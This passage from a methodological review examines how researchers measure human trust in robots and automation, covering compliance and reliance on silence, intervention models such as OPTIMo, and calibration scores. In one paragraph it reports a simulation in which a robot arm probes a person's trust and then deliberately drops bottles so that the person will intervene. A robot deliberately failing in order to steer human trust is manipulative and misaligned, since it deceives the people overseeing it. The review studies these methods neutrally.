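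When a robot gives advice, the rate at which people agree with it includes cases where they had already made the same choice. Suppose a person picks a route ten times and hears the robot's suggestion after each pick. The suggestion matches the person's pick seven times, and the person switches to it in one of the other three cases. They end up agreeing with the robot 80% of the time, but its advice changed their mind in only one of the three cases where they first disagreed. Kohn and colleagues note that some researchers therefore count only the cases of initial disagreement.

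Response times are harder to interpret than rates because greater trust can shorten or lengthen them. A person who trusts a robot's recommendation may accept it quickly. A person who trusts a robot to run on its own may be doing something else when it fails, and so take longer to respond. Kohn and colleagues report mixed evidence on response times. Average takeover times can also mislead, because people who never took over have no time to record, and leaving them out omits the slowest responses.

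Researchers usually take gaze and other kinds of checking as signs of low trust. An eye tracker records how often and how long a person looks at the area where the robot is working. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments on automation other than robots. Participants who trusted the automation's performance more looked at it less, but there was no such link for trust in how the automation worked or why its designers had built it. Gaze may therefore be a better guide to beliefs about performance than to trust in general. People also look at things because they are interesting, and Kohn and colleagues mention evidence that people with too little to do check automation routinely. Some experimenters impose a penalty for checking, such as a 30-second delay, so that people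 check only when they feel they need to.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

Suppose the table-clearing arm has a warning light that comes on when its grip seems weak. A person can respond to the light by taking the glass, or to its absence by leaving the arm alone. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), called the first response compliance and the second reliance. This report calls the second "reliance on silence" to distinguish it from reliance in general. Meyer had already seen signs of the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), an experiment in which students searched for visual signals with the help of a warning indicator.

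Complying with a warning system's alerts makes sense if most of them are true, and relying on its silence makes sense if there is usually no danger when the system is silent. One might therefore expect false alarms to reduce only compliance, and misses to reduce only reliance on silence.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students and a warning aid that was not a robot. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group had an aid that caught all 40 of these failures but gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth had an aid that gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Both faulty aids were correct in 48 of the 80 trials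 (60%), and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

The table shows how often students' responses agreed with each faulty aid. The last two rows combine the rates above them, weighted by the number of trials.

| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with true alerts | 93% of 40 | 100% of 8 |
| Agreement with false alarms | 35% of 32 | None occurred |
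| Agreement with correct silences | 92% of 8 | 82% of 40 |
| Agreement with silence during a failure | None occurred | 5% of 32 |
| Compliance overall | 67% | 100% |
| Reliance on silence overall | 92% | 48% |

So two equally reliable aids produced opposite patterns, both of them sensible. A single figure for "how much people relied on the aid" would have mixed the two patterns together.

The rates also don't show how people reached their answers. Students agreed with 93% of true alerts from the aid prone to false alarms, almost as many as the 96% with the perfect aid. But they took 1.69 seconds to respond to those alerts, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid, which suggests that they checked the gauge first. Students with the miss-prone aid showed no such delay, responding to its alerts in 0.37 seconds.

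False alarms also affected what students did when the aid was silent. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. But they followed the target much less accurately than users of the perfect aid, even in trials with no alert. Dixon and colleagues infer that these students kept looking at the gauge. This loss of reliance showed in their performance on the second task but not in the agreement rate calculated from their key presses. They agreed with correct silences 92% of the time, compared with 93% for users of the perfect aid.

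*Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* found the same asymmetry in a separate experiment. Changing the share of alerts that were true affected both people's compliance with alerts and their reliance on silence, but changing the share of silences that were safe did not affect compliance. The asymmetry appeared in response times and in how much evidence people needed before acting, but not in their stated confidence.

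One explanation is that false alarms are more noticeable. An unnecessary alarm interrupts people, while a miss may pass unseen, so false alarms might damage people's opinion of the whole system more. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision*, made both kinds of error equally noticeable for 68 people who monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Trust fell by similar amounts with either faulty aid. People complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the silence of the aid prone to false alarms. This supports Meyer's distinction, but it does not settle whether false alarms still reduce reliance on silence. Dixon's students also agreed with silence more often when their aid was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses. The spillover appeared in how well they followed the target,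 where students with the aid prone to false alarms did worse than those with a perfect aid or no aid.

A researcher studying the arm with the warning light therefore needs two rates. People may stop the arm while the light is off because it has broken glasses without warning, or because frequent false alarms have led them to watch everything the arm does.

### One belief, different interventions

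Most robot arms have no warning light, so the person beside them decides action by action whether to intervene. Chen and colleagues studied this decision by recruiting 231 people online, of whom 222 gave usable data. The table in the study held three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. At each step, participants watched a video of the arm reaching for an object, chose whether to intervene, and saw the result. They then answered four of Muir's trust items, which Chen and colleagues averaged into a score from 1 to 7.

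The participants knew how many points each outcome was worth. Stepping in always scored zero. If a success gains *s* points, a failure loses *L* points, and the arm succeeds with probability *p*, then leaving it alone earns on average

*ps* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L* / (*s* + *L*). Dropping the bottle carries no penalty, so *L* is 0 and leaving the arm alone is worthwhile at any chance of success above zero. The threshold is 4 / (2 + 4), or two thirds, for the can and 9 / (3 + 9), or 75%, for the glass.

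Now take a person who believes that the arm succeeds 70% of the time with every object.

| Object | Points for success | Points for failure | Leaving it alone pays if success is above | Average points at 70% | Chance of stepping in under the softmax rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.7 | 33% |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 67% | 0.2 | 45% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 75% | −0.6 | 65% |

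If the person always picks the option with the better average, they let the arm take the bottles and the can and stop it only at the glass. They intervene in one of five actions, or 20%. With the same 70% belief about the arm, they would intervene every time if the table held five glasses and never if it held five bottles.

Real people are less consistent, so Chen and colleagues assumed that they follow a softmax rule, which makes them more likely, but not certain, to choose the better option. If leaving the arm alone is worth *v* points on average, the chance that a person does so is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ). The last column of the table applies this rule to the 70% belief. The chance of intervening is nearly twice as high for the glass as for the bottle.

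The thresholds also limit what a researcher can learn from one decision. Someone who follows the points and leaves the glass to the arm must think the arm succeeds more than 75% of the time, but their estimate could be 76% or 99%. Varying the stakes narrows the range. If a person lets the arm handle the can but stops it from handling the glass, their estimate is between 67% and 75%, provided they expect the arm to handle both equally well.

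The participants behaved broadly as expected from the points. They let the arm take bottles even when their trust was low, and tended to stop it at the glass unless their trust was high. Chen and colleagues compared two statistical models of these choices. In one, a person's belief about each object stayed fixed, and in the other it rose and fell with their trust. The second fitted better, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40. The gain is small, and the second model has an extra parameter for each object, so some improvement was likely even if trust had no influence. The object influenced these decisions more clearly than the trust score did.

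### What happened when the arm started with the bottles

Chen and colleagues used the results to plan the arm's behaviour. Trust had tended to rise when participants saw the arm succeed, and to stay level or fall slightly when they intervened. An arm that reaches for the glass first therefore does so when people trust it least. The researchers' planning program had the arm start with the bottles, where people rarely intervene, and move on to the glass last. They compared this arm with one that did not take trust into account and started with the most valuable object, the glass, although both arms always succeeded.

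In the online experiment, 101 people worked with the trust-aware arm and 100 with the other. People with the trust-aware arm intervened 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In the laboratory, 20 people worked with a real arm, ten in each group. Nobody in the trust-aware group stopped the arm from taking the can. Two people in that group stopped it from taking the glass, 71% fewer than the seven in the other group. The trust-aware teams also scored significantly more points in both experiments.

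But average trust scores did not change in significantly different ways in the two groups, even though the order of the objects had a large effect on interventions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the average hides differences in timing, because people who let the arm take the glass at the start gained more trust from that early success, which offset the interventions by others. Whether or not they are right, a researcher who saw only the intervention rates could have concluded that one group trusted the arm much more over the whole session, which the questionnaires do not support.

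A low intervention rate was good in these experiments because the arm never failed. In a later simulation, Chen and colleagues gave the arm a 90% chance of breaking the glass, so people should step in. They also allowed it to fail on purpose. The program that maximised points had the arm reach for the can first, as a test. If the simulated person did not step in, the program estimated that their trust was high, and the arm then deliberately dropped bottles so that the person would step in at the glass. This approach averaged −1.36 points over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.65 for a program that maximised trust.

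### Inferring trust from interventions

The planning program treated trust as a hidden variable, meaning one that affects behaviour but that nobody observes directly. It estimated trust from what the arm and the person did, without access to anyone's questionnaire answers.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, people with low trust stop the arm at the glass 80% of the time and people with high trust do so 20% of the time. The program starts with a 50% probability for each level of trust. If the person stops the arm, the probability that their trust is low rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If the rates at a bottle are 12% and 10%, an intervention there raises the probability of low trust only from 50% to about 55%. Chen and colleagues' program does the same calculation with seven levels of trust, and after each action it also adjusts for the effect that a success, failure or intervention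 usually has on trust.

Another well-known method is OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model of Xu and Dudek. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, tested it on 21 people who supervised a simulated drone as it followed roads and coastlines. They could take over the steering whenever they liked. Every few seconds, OPTIMo updates an estimate of trust between 0 and 1. It first moves the estimate up or down according to how well the drone is performing and whether its performance has just changed. It then gives more weight to levels of trust that would explain what the person just did. The chance of an intervention is

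*P* = *S*(*b* + *w*₁ × trust + *w*₂ × change in trust + *w*₃ × outside cause),

where *S* is the same S-shaped function as in the softmax rule above. The constant *b* reflects a person's general tendency to intervene, which Xu calls a predisposition to micromanage. The last term covers reasons that have nothing to do with trust, such as a decision to send the drone along a different road. Without it, the model would treat every change of plan as a sign of lost trust.

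OPTIMo learns these values separately for each person because an intervention can indicate different levels of trust in different people. For one participant, *b* was 131.2 and *w*₁ was −157.1. If trust is steady and there is no outside cause, the model gives this participant a 99.6% chance of intervening at a trust level of 0.80 and about a 0.4% chance at 0.87. This person could therefore intervene even when their trust is quite high.

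Estimates like these can help a robot choose its actions, but researchers cannot use them to show that trust predicts reliance. If a supervisor dozes off for ten minutes while the drone flies normally, they don't intervene, so the model's estimate of their trust rises. Estimated trust will then closely match the intervention rate even if trust has no effect on interventions, because the model calculated the estimate from the interventions.

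A fair test needs a measure of trust that does not come from the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Chen and colleagues had one, because participants kept answering Muir's items while the program ignored their answers. Xu instead withheld the interventions that OPTIMo had to predict. He fitted the model to each person using five sessions and tested it on five more, where it predicted interventions from the drone's performance, outside causes and the person's own reports of trust. For the participant described above, 72% of these predictions were correct. Withholding the interventions doesn't isolate the role of trust, since the drone's errors could have prompted them directly. The figure is also hard to judge without knowing how often the person intervened. If they left the drone alone in 72% of the time windows, a model that always predicted "no intervention" would do equally well.

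*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) predicts trust from the robot's record of successes and failures, without using interventions, and checks the predictions against people's own ratings. Its model came closer to those ratings than a version of OPTIMo limited to the same information. This result shows that a robot's record helps to predict the trust people report, but not whether their reports predict what they do.

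The estimate of trust also depends on how the researcher assumes people act when they don't trust the robot. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) contrasts two assumptions. In a "reverse-psychology" model, a person who doesn't trust the robot's advice does the opposite. In a "disuse" model, that person ignores the advice and decides for themselves, which may still lead them to do what the robot suggested. Suppose someone follows the robot's advice 90% of the time, and would have made the same choice unaided 80% of the time. If trust is the chance of accepting the advice as given, their trust is 0.9 under the first model. Under the second, it is only 0.5, because the person accepts half of the advice outright and agrees with 80% of the rest by their own judgement.

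### What else changes the rates

Pagliarani and colleagues consider reliance, compliance, monitoring and intervention more informative than ratings of trust. They are right if the aim is to find out whether people will use a robot, since behaviour is direct evidence of that. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about trust first has to account for other causes of the behaviour, including workload, people's confidence in their own skill and several factors introduced by the design of the task. Kohn and colleagues recommend collecting ratings alongside behaviour to help separate the effect of trust from other causes.

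Intervention rates depend partly on the penalty for stepping in, which was zero in Chen and colleagues' task. With a 3-point penalty, leaving the glass to the arm would be the better choice whenever 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) exceeded −3, which lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. A person who thinks the arm succeeds 60% of the time would therefore stop it if there were no penalty but leave it alone if there were. In Xu's study, participants' scores grew at only a tenth of the usual rate while they steered, so the two studies' intervention rates are not comparable, even apart from the difference between an arm and a drone. Kohn and colleagues also describe a reluctance to switch between manual and automatic control, which acts as a further deterrent to stepping in.

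Curiosity can make people rely on a robot they don't trust. Suppose a person thinks there is a 70% chance that the arm can handle glasses every time and a 30% chance that it will break every one. Letting it take a single glass loses 0.6 points on average, so with one glass on the table they should step in. With two glasses, they can let the arm try the first and use the result to decide whether to let it take the second. This adds a 70% chance of gaining another 3 points, or 2.1 points on average, so the experiment is worth 1.5 points overall. The person's opinion of the arm is the same in both cases. People have even less to lose by experimenting in an online study like Chen and colleagues', where participants received a dollar for completing the task and glasses broke only in a video.

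People also intervene to teach. Xu developed a system in which a robot adjusts its settings to match how a person steers it during a takeover. Someone who expects such a robot to learn quickly has good reason to correct it often, so frequent interventions may reflect confidence in it. Pagliarani and colleagues propose using interventions and corrected movements to estimate which motions people find predictable. A person might correct a robot arm for taking an odd route to the tray while still trusting it not to break the glass.

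Finally, a person may have no real alternative. If every parcel in a warehouse arrives by robot, the workers accept 100% of the robot's deliveries whatever they think of it. A stop button that is out of reach has much the same effect. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust can explain how a system's errors affect people's dependence on it only if people have a clear choice and take some risk by depending on it. The warehouse does not meet the first condition, though the workers may be taking a risk. The bottles in Chen and colleagues' task meet the first condition but not the second.

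### What a log must record

Many systems record only the moments when a person touches the controls, which gives the numerator of an intervention rate but not the denominator. The log must also include every robot action the person let pass and whether they could have stopped it, that is, whether they were present, could see the robot, had working controls and had enough time.

The difference can be large. Suppose an arm makes 100 moves and a person stops 12 of them, a raw intervention rate of 12%. Sixty of the moves were with plastic bottles, which the person had no reason to stop, and the person was out of the room for another ten. Three of the 12 interventions happened because the person wanted the glass somewhere else. If those three are excluded, the person intervened nine times in the 30 moves where something was at stake and they could act, a rate of 30%.

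For each action, the log should therefore include the object or task, the consequences of a failure, and the burden of stepping in. It should also include any outside event that could explain an intervention, and the person's own reason if a brief question afterwards wouldn't disturb the task. If the robot gives advice, the log should include the person's choice before they heard it. If it gives alerts, the log should include the time of each alert and response, as well as the periods without alerts. If the robot learns from corrections, the log should include its software version and whether the person knew it was learning.

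Kohn and colleagues warn about the common practice of reducing a block of decisions to one proportion, which hides the order of events just as the area under the trust curve does. Someone with a compliance rate of 0.8 may have refused the first of five recommendations because they were new and cautious, or the last because they had just seen an error. The same rate can also mean different things for different kinds of robot. Rejecting a suggestion takes a word or a click, but taking over from a moving robot means doing its job. A person who follows 80% of one robot's advice and lets another complete 80% of its actions therefore does not necessarily trust them equally.

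## How is reported trust compared with the robot's reliability?

Researchers can tell whether trust is calibrated only by comparing a trust score or intervention rate with what the robot can do. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed how studies make that comparison in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. They found more than 1,000 papers on automation of all kinds, including some on robots, and kept the 96 that measured trust, defined or varied the system's ability, and related the two. They excluded studies that only asked whether explanations raise trust. Only two of the 96 papers came from medicine, where many other studies tried to raise trust regardless of how well the system worked.

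In most of the 96 papers, the researchers controlled how often the system failed, so they knew its reliability without measuring it. None of the studies took place in the field. The most common way to score calibration was to compare average trust between a more reliable system and a less reliable one. Some researchers correlated trust with reliability instead, and 18 papers compared people's behaviour with the best behaviour for the task. Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure often limits what a study can show about an intervention. The first two methods, which use ratings, can show that trust responds to reliability, but not that trust is at the right level.

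### Comparing average trust

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns people to a robot arm that succeeds 90% of the time or one that succeeds 60% of the time, and people trust the more reliable arm more. If the arms differ in nothing else, their reliability caused the difference in trust. Benk and Sokol note that researchers call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and a randomised comparison tests for that causal link.

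But the comparison shows only that people trust the better arm more than the worse one. As Wischnewski and colleagues point out, they may still overtrust the worse arm, or both. Suppose people expect the better arm to succeed 97% of the time and the worse one 85%. The 12-point difference could be highly significant, yet both groups overtrust their arm. People with the worse arm would also leave wine glasses to it, because 85% is above the 75% threshold from Chen and colleagues' table-clearing task. At the arm's true success rate of 60%, they would lose an average of 1.8 points per glass.

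Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study by Khastgir and colleagues in which drivers who learned about an automated vehicle's capabilities and limitations trusted it more, whether or not it was highly capable. Accidents with the less capable vehicle fell, so the information probably helped. The higher trust ratings alone could not have shown this, because trust in the less capable vehicle might have risen higher than its capabilities justified.

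Differences between people also affect the ratings. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people each completed 40 trials with automation at one of several levels of reliability. Both the automation's reliability and people's general readiness to trust predicted how much they trusted it afterwards, on all three of the study's trust measures. Random assignment balances such differences between groups on average, so group means can still be compared. But one person's score is hard to interpret, because a high rating may reflect the person's readiness to trust as well as the system's reliability.

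Reported trust sometimes does not follow reliability. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had people identify colours with the help of an automated aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust ratings did not differ between the groups at any stage, but people's dependence on the aid followed its reliability, which suggests that they noticed the changes even though their ratings did not reflect them.

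### Correlating trust with reliability

Researchers can also follow the same person through several levels of reliability. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) did this with automation whose reliability ranged from 80% to 95%. One of their measures was trust sensitivity, which is how much a person's trust changes when the automation's reliability changes. This is close to what Lee and See call resolution. Merritt and colleagues warn that a very sensitive person may overreact to a change and make poor decisions about when to rely on the system.

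In the invented example below, three people estimate how often a robot succeeds at four tasks. The slope is how many points a person's estimate rises, on average, for each one-point rise in the robot's actual success rate. Each error is the person's estimate minus the actual success rate.

| | Robot's reliability | Ella | Finn | Gita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 50% | 80% | 35% | 52% |
| Task 2 | 60% | 85% | 55% | 58% |
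| Task 3 | 70% | 90% | 75% | 73% |
| Task 4 | 80% | 95% | 95% | 77% |
| Correlation with reliability | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Slope | | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Average signed error | | +22.5 points | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute error | | 22.5 points | 10 points | 2.5 points |

A correlation measures how closely the estimates follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope or height. Ella has a perfect correlation but overestimates the robot at every task. Finn also has a perfect correlation, but with estimates that change twice as fast as the robot's reliability. Gita is by far the most accurate of the three but has the lowest correlation. The slope is a better measure of sensitivity and should be near 1. A slope of 1 does not rule out overtrust, because someone who adds 20 points to every true rate also has that slope.

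In *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues (2024) correlated people's trust in a virtual agent with its accuracy in four kinds of team. Eighty people searched for victims in a simulated disaster area with the agent, RescueBot, which advised them three times on whether to shelter from rain. Its advice was right, then wrong, then right again, so its cumulative accuracy was 100%, then 50%, then 67%. After each round, people rated eight trust items from 1 to 5. The rank correlations between trust and accuracy were 0.40 and 0.42 in the two kinds of team without joint actions, 0.60 in teams where people and RescueBot could act together, and 0.69 in teams where they had to.

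Verhagen and colleagues suggest that joint action made calibration more accurate. The correlations show that trust followed accuracy more consistently in teams that had to act together, partly because trust changed more in those teams. After the wrong advice, their average trust fell by 1.13 points, compared with 0.67 points in teams whose members could do everything alone. The correlations cannot show which fall was closer to the right size. RescueBot had given only two pieces of advice by then, so a cautious person might reasonably have lowered their trust only a little.

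### Signed and absolute errors

*Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* describes calibration as the difference between a person's trust and the robot's reliability. If a person estimates a success rate of *p* and the robot's reliability is *R*, the signed error is *p* − *R* and the absolute error is |*p* − *R*|. A positive signed error indicates overtrust, and a negative one indicates undertrust.

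Signed errors can cancel across people, just as Ana's cancelled across objects. Suppose an arm succeeds 70% of the time, and five people estimate its success rate at 95% and another five at 45%. The average estimate is 70% and the average signed error is zero, but everyone is wrong by 25 points. With Chen and colleagues' payoffs, an arm at 70% should handle the fish can but not the wine glass. The five who say 95% would let it take both, and the five who say 45% would stop it both times, so each person would get one of the two decisions wrong.

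The average absolute error is 25 points, which shows that people's estimates are off but not whether they are too high or too low. Because absolute errors never cancel out, the average also includes random variation in people's answers. Someone whose estimates are 10 points too high half the time and 10 points too low the other half has an average absolute error of 10 points, even with no tendency to overtrust or undertrust the robot. Reporting both signed and absolute error avoids these misreadings.

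A tolerance band divides people or moments into three groups. With a band of 10 points either side of the robot's reliability, five of the ten people above overtrust the arm, five undertrust it and none are calibrated. The result depends on the width of the band and on how well the researcher knows the robot's reliability. If an arm has been tested only 15 times and succeeded 12 times, someone who estimates 65% falls outside a 10-point band around the observed 80%, but 65% may be the arm's true reliability.

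When a robot is very reliable, apparent undertrust may partly reflect careless answers. A person can underestimate a 95% success rate by up to 95 points but overestimate it by at most 5. If people picked numbers between 0 and 100 at random, their answers would average 50, and they would seem to undertrust the robot by 45 points.

### Why a trust score of 70 is not an estimate of 70%

The calculations above assume that people estimate a success rate, but most studies ask for a trust rating, which has a different unit. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, for example, people rated the statement "I can trust the automated system" on a slider from "Disagree" through "Neutral" to "Agree", while the system's reliability varied between 50% and 100%. A mark 70% of the way along the slider means mild agreement, not an expectation that the system will be right 70%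 of the time. Someone with that expectation might disagree completely because they wouldn't trust a system that is wrong three times in ten.

Trust reported as a percentage still isn't directly comparable with a robot's reliability. Scores on Schaefer's percentage scale, for instance, also reflect friendliness. Even with a single question such as "How much do you trust this arm, from 0 to 100%?", people must decide for themselves what 70% trust means. Their answers may also depend on the stakes. Someone who expects an arm to succeed 95% of the time might give it 90 for carrying bottles and 40 for carrying a baby.

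The way a trust rating is converted to a percentage can decide whether people seem to overtrust a system. After RescueBot's third piece of advice, average trust was 3.69 out of 5 in the teams whose members could do everything alone. Treating 1 as 0% and 5 as 100% gives (3.69 − 1) / 4, or 67%. This equals RescueBot's accuracy, so people look perfectly calibrated. Dividing 3.69 by 5 instead gives 74%, so the same people seem to overtrust it by 7 points. Their answers don't show whether either conversion is right.

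In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) plan to compare trust, reliance and capability on ratio scales, on which zero means none and 80 means twice as much as 40. In their game, people sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and choose how much of the work to give to an automated agent, Otto. Otto never sorts a piece wrongly, but it reaches only 20%, 50% or 80% of them in time. Capability and reliance both fit a ratio scale, since 80% of the pieces is twice as many as 40%. But a person who rates their trust at 80 may not trust Otto twice as much as someone who rates it at 40. The design can show how the three numbers change together, but not, without further evidence, that 50 is the correct trust rating for an agent that reaches half of the pieces.

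### A tolerance band in use

*CRiDiT* judges calibration by applying a tolerance band to two scales that may not match. Fifteen people worked on hiring, financial or legal tasks with a chatbot rather than a robot, over 144 recorded steps. The software kept one estimate of the person's trust and one of the chatbot's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. It counted the person as calibrated if the two differed by no more than 0.08 in hiring, 0.07 in finance and 0.06 in law.

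The chatbot's estimate started at 0.925, its language model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. The person's estimate started from their questionnaire answers, rescaled from 1–7 to 0–1, so an average answer of 5 became 0.67. All 15 sessions started in "under-trust" before anyone had used the chatbot, even though participants' intention to trust it averaged 5.0 out of 7. To start out calibrated in the legal task, a person would have needed an average answer of about 6.2. Nobody could have started in overtrust in the hiring task, because that required a score above 1.005 (0.925 + 0.08) and the scale ends at 1.

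The timing of the measurements also made trust look more miscalibrated than it was. When an observer planted a flaw in the chatbot's next answer, the software lowered the chatbot's score before the participant had seen that answer. In one session this raised the gap to 0.38, mostly because the participant had not yet had a chance to react. The gap fell to 0.16 once the participant had seen and rated the flawed answer. Researchers who compare trust with a robot's current reliability should likewise allow for what the person has been able to observe.

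The paper acknowledges that its design imposed the initial under-trust and that nobody has validated the comparison between the two scales. It recommends starting from evidence about the task at hand, or leaving the calibration state undefined until there is enough evidence. Narrower bands for riskier tasks didn't work as intended. The legal task had the narrowest band, but people were outside it in only 64% of steps, compared with 82% in finance. This was because the gaps in the legal task happened to be smaller.

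### Labelling scores without measuring capability

*How Much Trust is Enough?* proposes interpreting scores on the Human-Computer Trust Scale without measuring capability. People rate the scale's nine statements from 1 to 5, and other researchers have adapted the scale for robots. An average of 2.30 or below would indicate undertrust, 2.31 to 3.60 adequate trust, and 3.61 or above overtrust.

The ranges come from surveys of 938 people, who watched a short video about either police use of facial recognition or payment by face. They answered the nine items and chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers merged neighbouring descriptions until the average scores of the remaining four groups differed significantly in both surveys, and derived the ranges from those averages. Because the researchers had already decided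 that moderate-to-high trust is usually best, they treated the lowest description as a sign of undertrust and the highest as a sign of overtrust.

The paper presents the ranges as a starting point for interpretation, not as a norm. According to the paper, setting them involved a good deal of subjective judgement, the two technologies were similar, and scores are sensitive to context and sample size. The paper also recommends research into whether the "adequate" range reflects appropriate trust. That range lies around the middle of the scale, possibly because of how the researchers merged the descriptions.

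A more basic problem is that nobody measured how well either system worked. An average answer of 4 is labeled "overtrust" whether the system fails every day or has never failed. The scale can also miss real overtrust, because it covers more than competence. Suppose a person gives an unreliable robot arm 5 out of 5 on both competence items, 3 on the three benevolence items and 2 on the two legal protection items, but strongly agrees on both risk items that using it is risky, which scores 1 each after reverse-scoring. The average is 25 / 9, or 2.8, which counts as adequate trust even though the person badly overestimates what the arm can do.

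The labels can show how a person's score compares with the scores of people who describe their trust in certain words. A score above 3.61 is similar to those of people who said they trusted the system completely. A researcher could use such a score to decide whom to interview about the robot's limits, but would need the robot's reliability record to call it overtrust.

Researchers can also avoid measuring capability by asking people whether their own trust is justified. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* does this because it has no data on system performance, and it calls the result "self-assessed" calibration. The label is accurate, but people who overtrust a robot usually don't know it, so they may well report that their trust is justified.

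Walker and colleagues argue on different grounds that researchers should assess the balance between trust and capability instead of measuring it objectively. They think assessment reveals more about how, when and why people use automation. In their example of good calibration, a driver gets ready to take over because they expect the car to ask for help, and this counts as well-calibrated trust however well the automation performs. This is a good argument for looking at what people understand as well as their scores. But an assessor still needs to know when the car is likely to ask for help. Their example of poor calibration is distrusting an automated car that drives safely, and to recognize that, an assessor needs to know that the car drives safely.

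### Asking for perceived reliability

Researchers can avoid the units problem by asking people to estimate the robot's success rate directly. The question should name the task and the conditions, such as "Out of the next 20 wine glasses on this table, how many will the arm carry to the tray without breaking them?" An answer of 16 means 80%, which the researcher can compare with the arm's measured record on the same task. Asking about each object separately also reveals patterns like Ana's.

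The researcher can also score estimates against individual attempts with the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the person's estimate and *o* is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. For someone who gives the same estimate for every attempt, the expected score is

(*p* − *R*)² + *R*(1 − *R*).

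The first part is the squared error of the estimate. Honest answers minimise it, because a person who believes the success rate is 80% expects their best score from saying 80%. The second part comes from the robot's unpredictability and would remain even if the person knew its reliability exactly.

In the example with four objects, Ana's expected Brier score is 0.149 and Ben's is 0.115, so the score distinguishes them even though both have an average signed error of zero. Someone who knew every success rate exactly would also score 0.115, to three decimal places. Scores for different robots are harder to compare, because a perfectly informed person would score 0.25 for a robot that succeeds half of the time but only about 0.02 for one that succeeds 98% of the time. Researchers comparing calibration across robots should therefore first subtract the score a perfectly informed person would get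 for each robot.

A correct estimate of a robot's overall reliability may be of little help in judging a particular attempt. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, observe that a supervisor who knows an AI agent was 99% accurate in testing still cannot tell whether the present case is the one in a hundred that it gets wrong. The present case may also differ from anything in the tests. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* makes the related point that people need to recognise when a system is more or less reliable and adapt to it.

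Asking for an estimate before each attempt can show whether people can tell which attempts are likely to succeed. Suppose an arm carries eight dry glasses safely and breaks two wet ones. One person gives it an 80% chance with every glass. Another gives it 95% with the dry glasses and 20% with the wet ones. Both average 80%, which matches the arm's success rate, but the first person's Brier score is 0.16 and the second's is 0.01 (lower is better). Only the second person knows which glasses to move by hand. The questions interrupt the task, though, and may draw people's attention to differences they would otherwise have missed.

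A success estimate also leaves out much of what trust questionnaires measure, including whether people think the robot's makers are honest and whether they feel comfortable beside the robot. It doesn't show how sure people are of their estimate, either. Someone who has watched a robot arm twice and someone who has watched it 200 times may both say 80%, but the newcomer should change their mind much more readily after a failure. Researchers can gauge how sure people are by asking for a plausible range as well as a single number.

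People may also estimate a system's reliability more accurately without changing what they are willing to do. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment by Bauhs and Cooke (1994) with an expert system, a computer program that gives specialist advice. Giving people information about the system brought their confidence in it closer to how reliable it actually was, but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

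## How is reliance compared with what the robot gets right and wrong?

Bauhs and Cooke's 1994 experiment was also one of the first to define trust calibration. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, they defined it as the relation between a user's reliance and a system's reliability. Both can be written as percentages, but the percentages can match even when a person relies on the robot at the wrong moments. Researchers therefore compare each decision with whether the robot was right on that occasion.

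### The two-by-two table

Each trial falls into one of four cells. The robot counts as right if it succeeds, or would have succeeded if left alone.

| | Robot right | Robot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person relies | Correct reliance | Over-reliance |
| Person does not rely | Under-reliance | Correct intervention |

The over-reliance rate is the share of the trials the robot gets wrong in which the person relies on it. The under-reliance rate is the share of the trials it gets right in which the person does not rely on it.

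Suppose a robot is right on 80 of 100 trials, and Hugo and Iris each rely on it 80 times. Hugo relies on it in the 80 trials it gets right. Iris relies on it in 60 of those and in all 20 that it gets wrong.

| | Hugo | Iris |
|---|---|---|
| Relied, robot right | 80 | 60 |
| Relied, robot wrong | 0 | 20 |
| Did not rely, robot right | 0 | 20 |
| Did not rely, robot wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Reliance rate | 80% | 80% |
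| Over-reliance rate | 0% | 100% |
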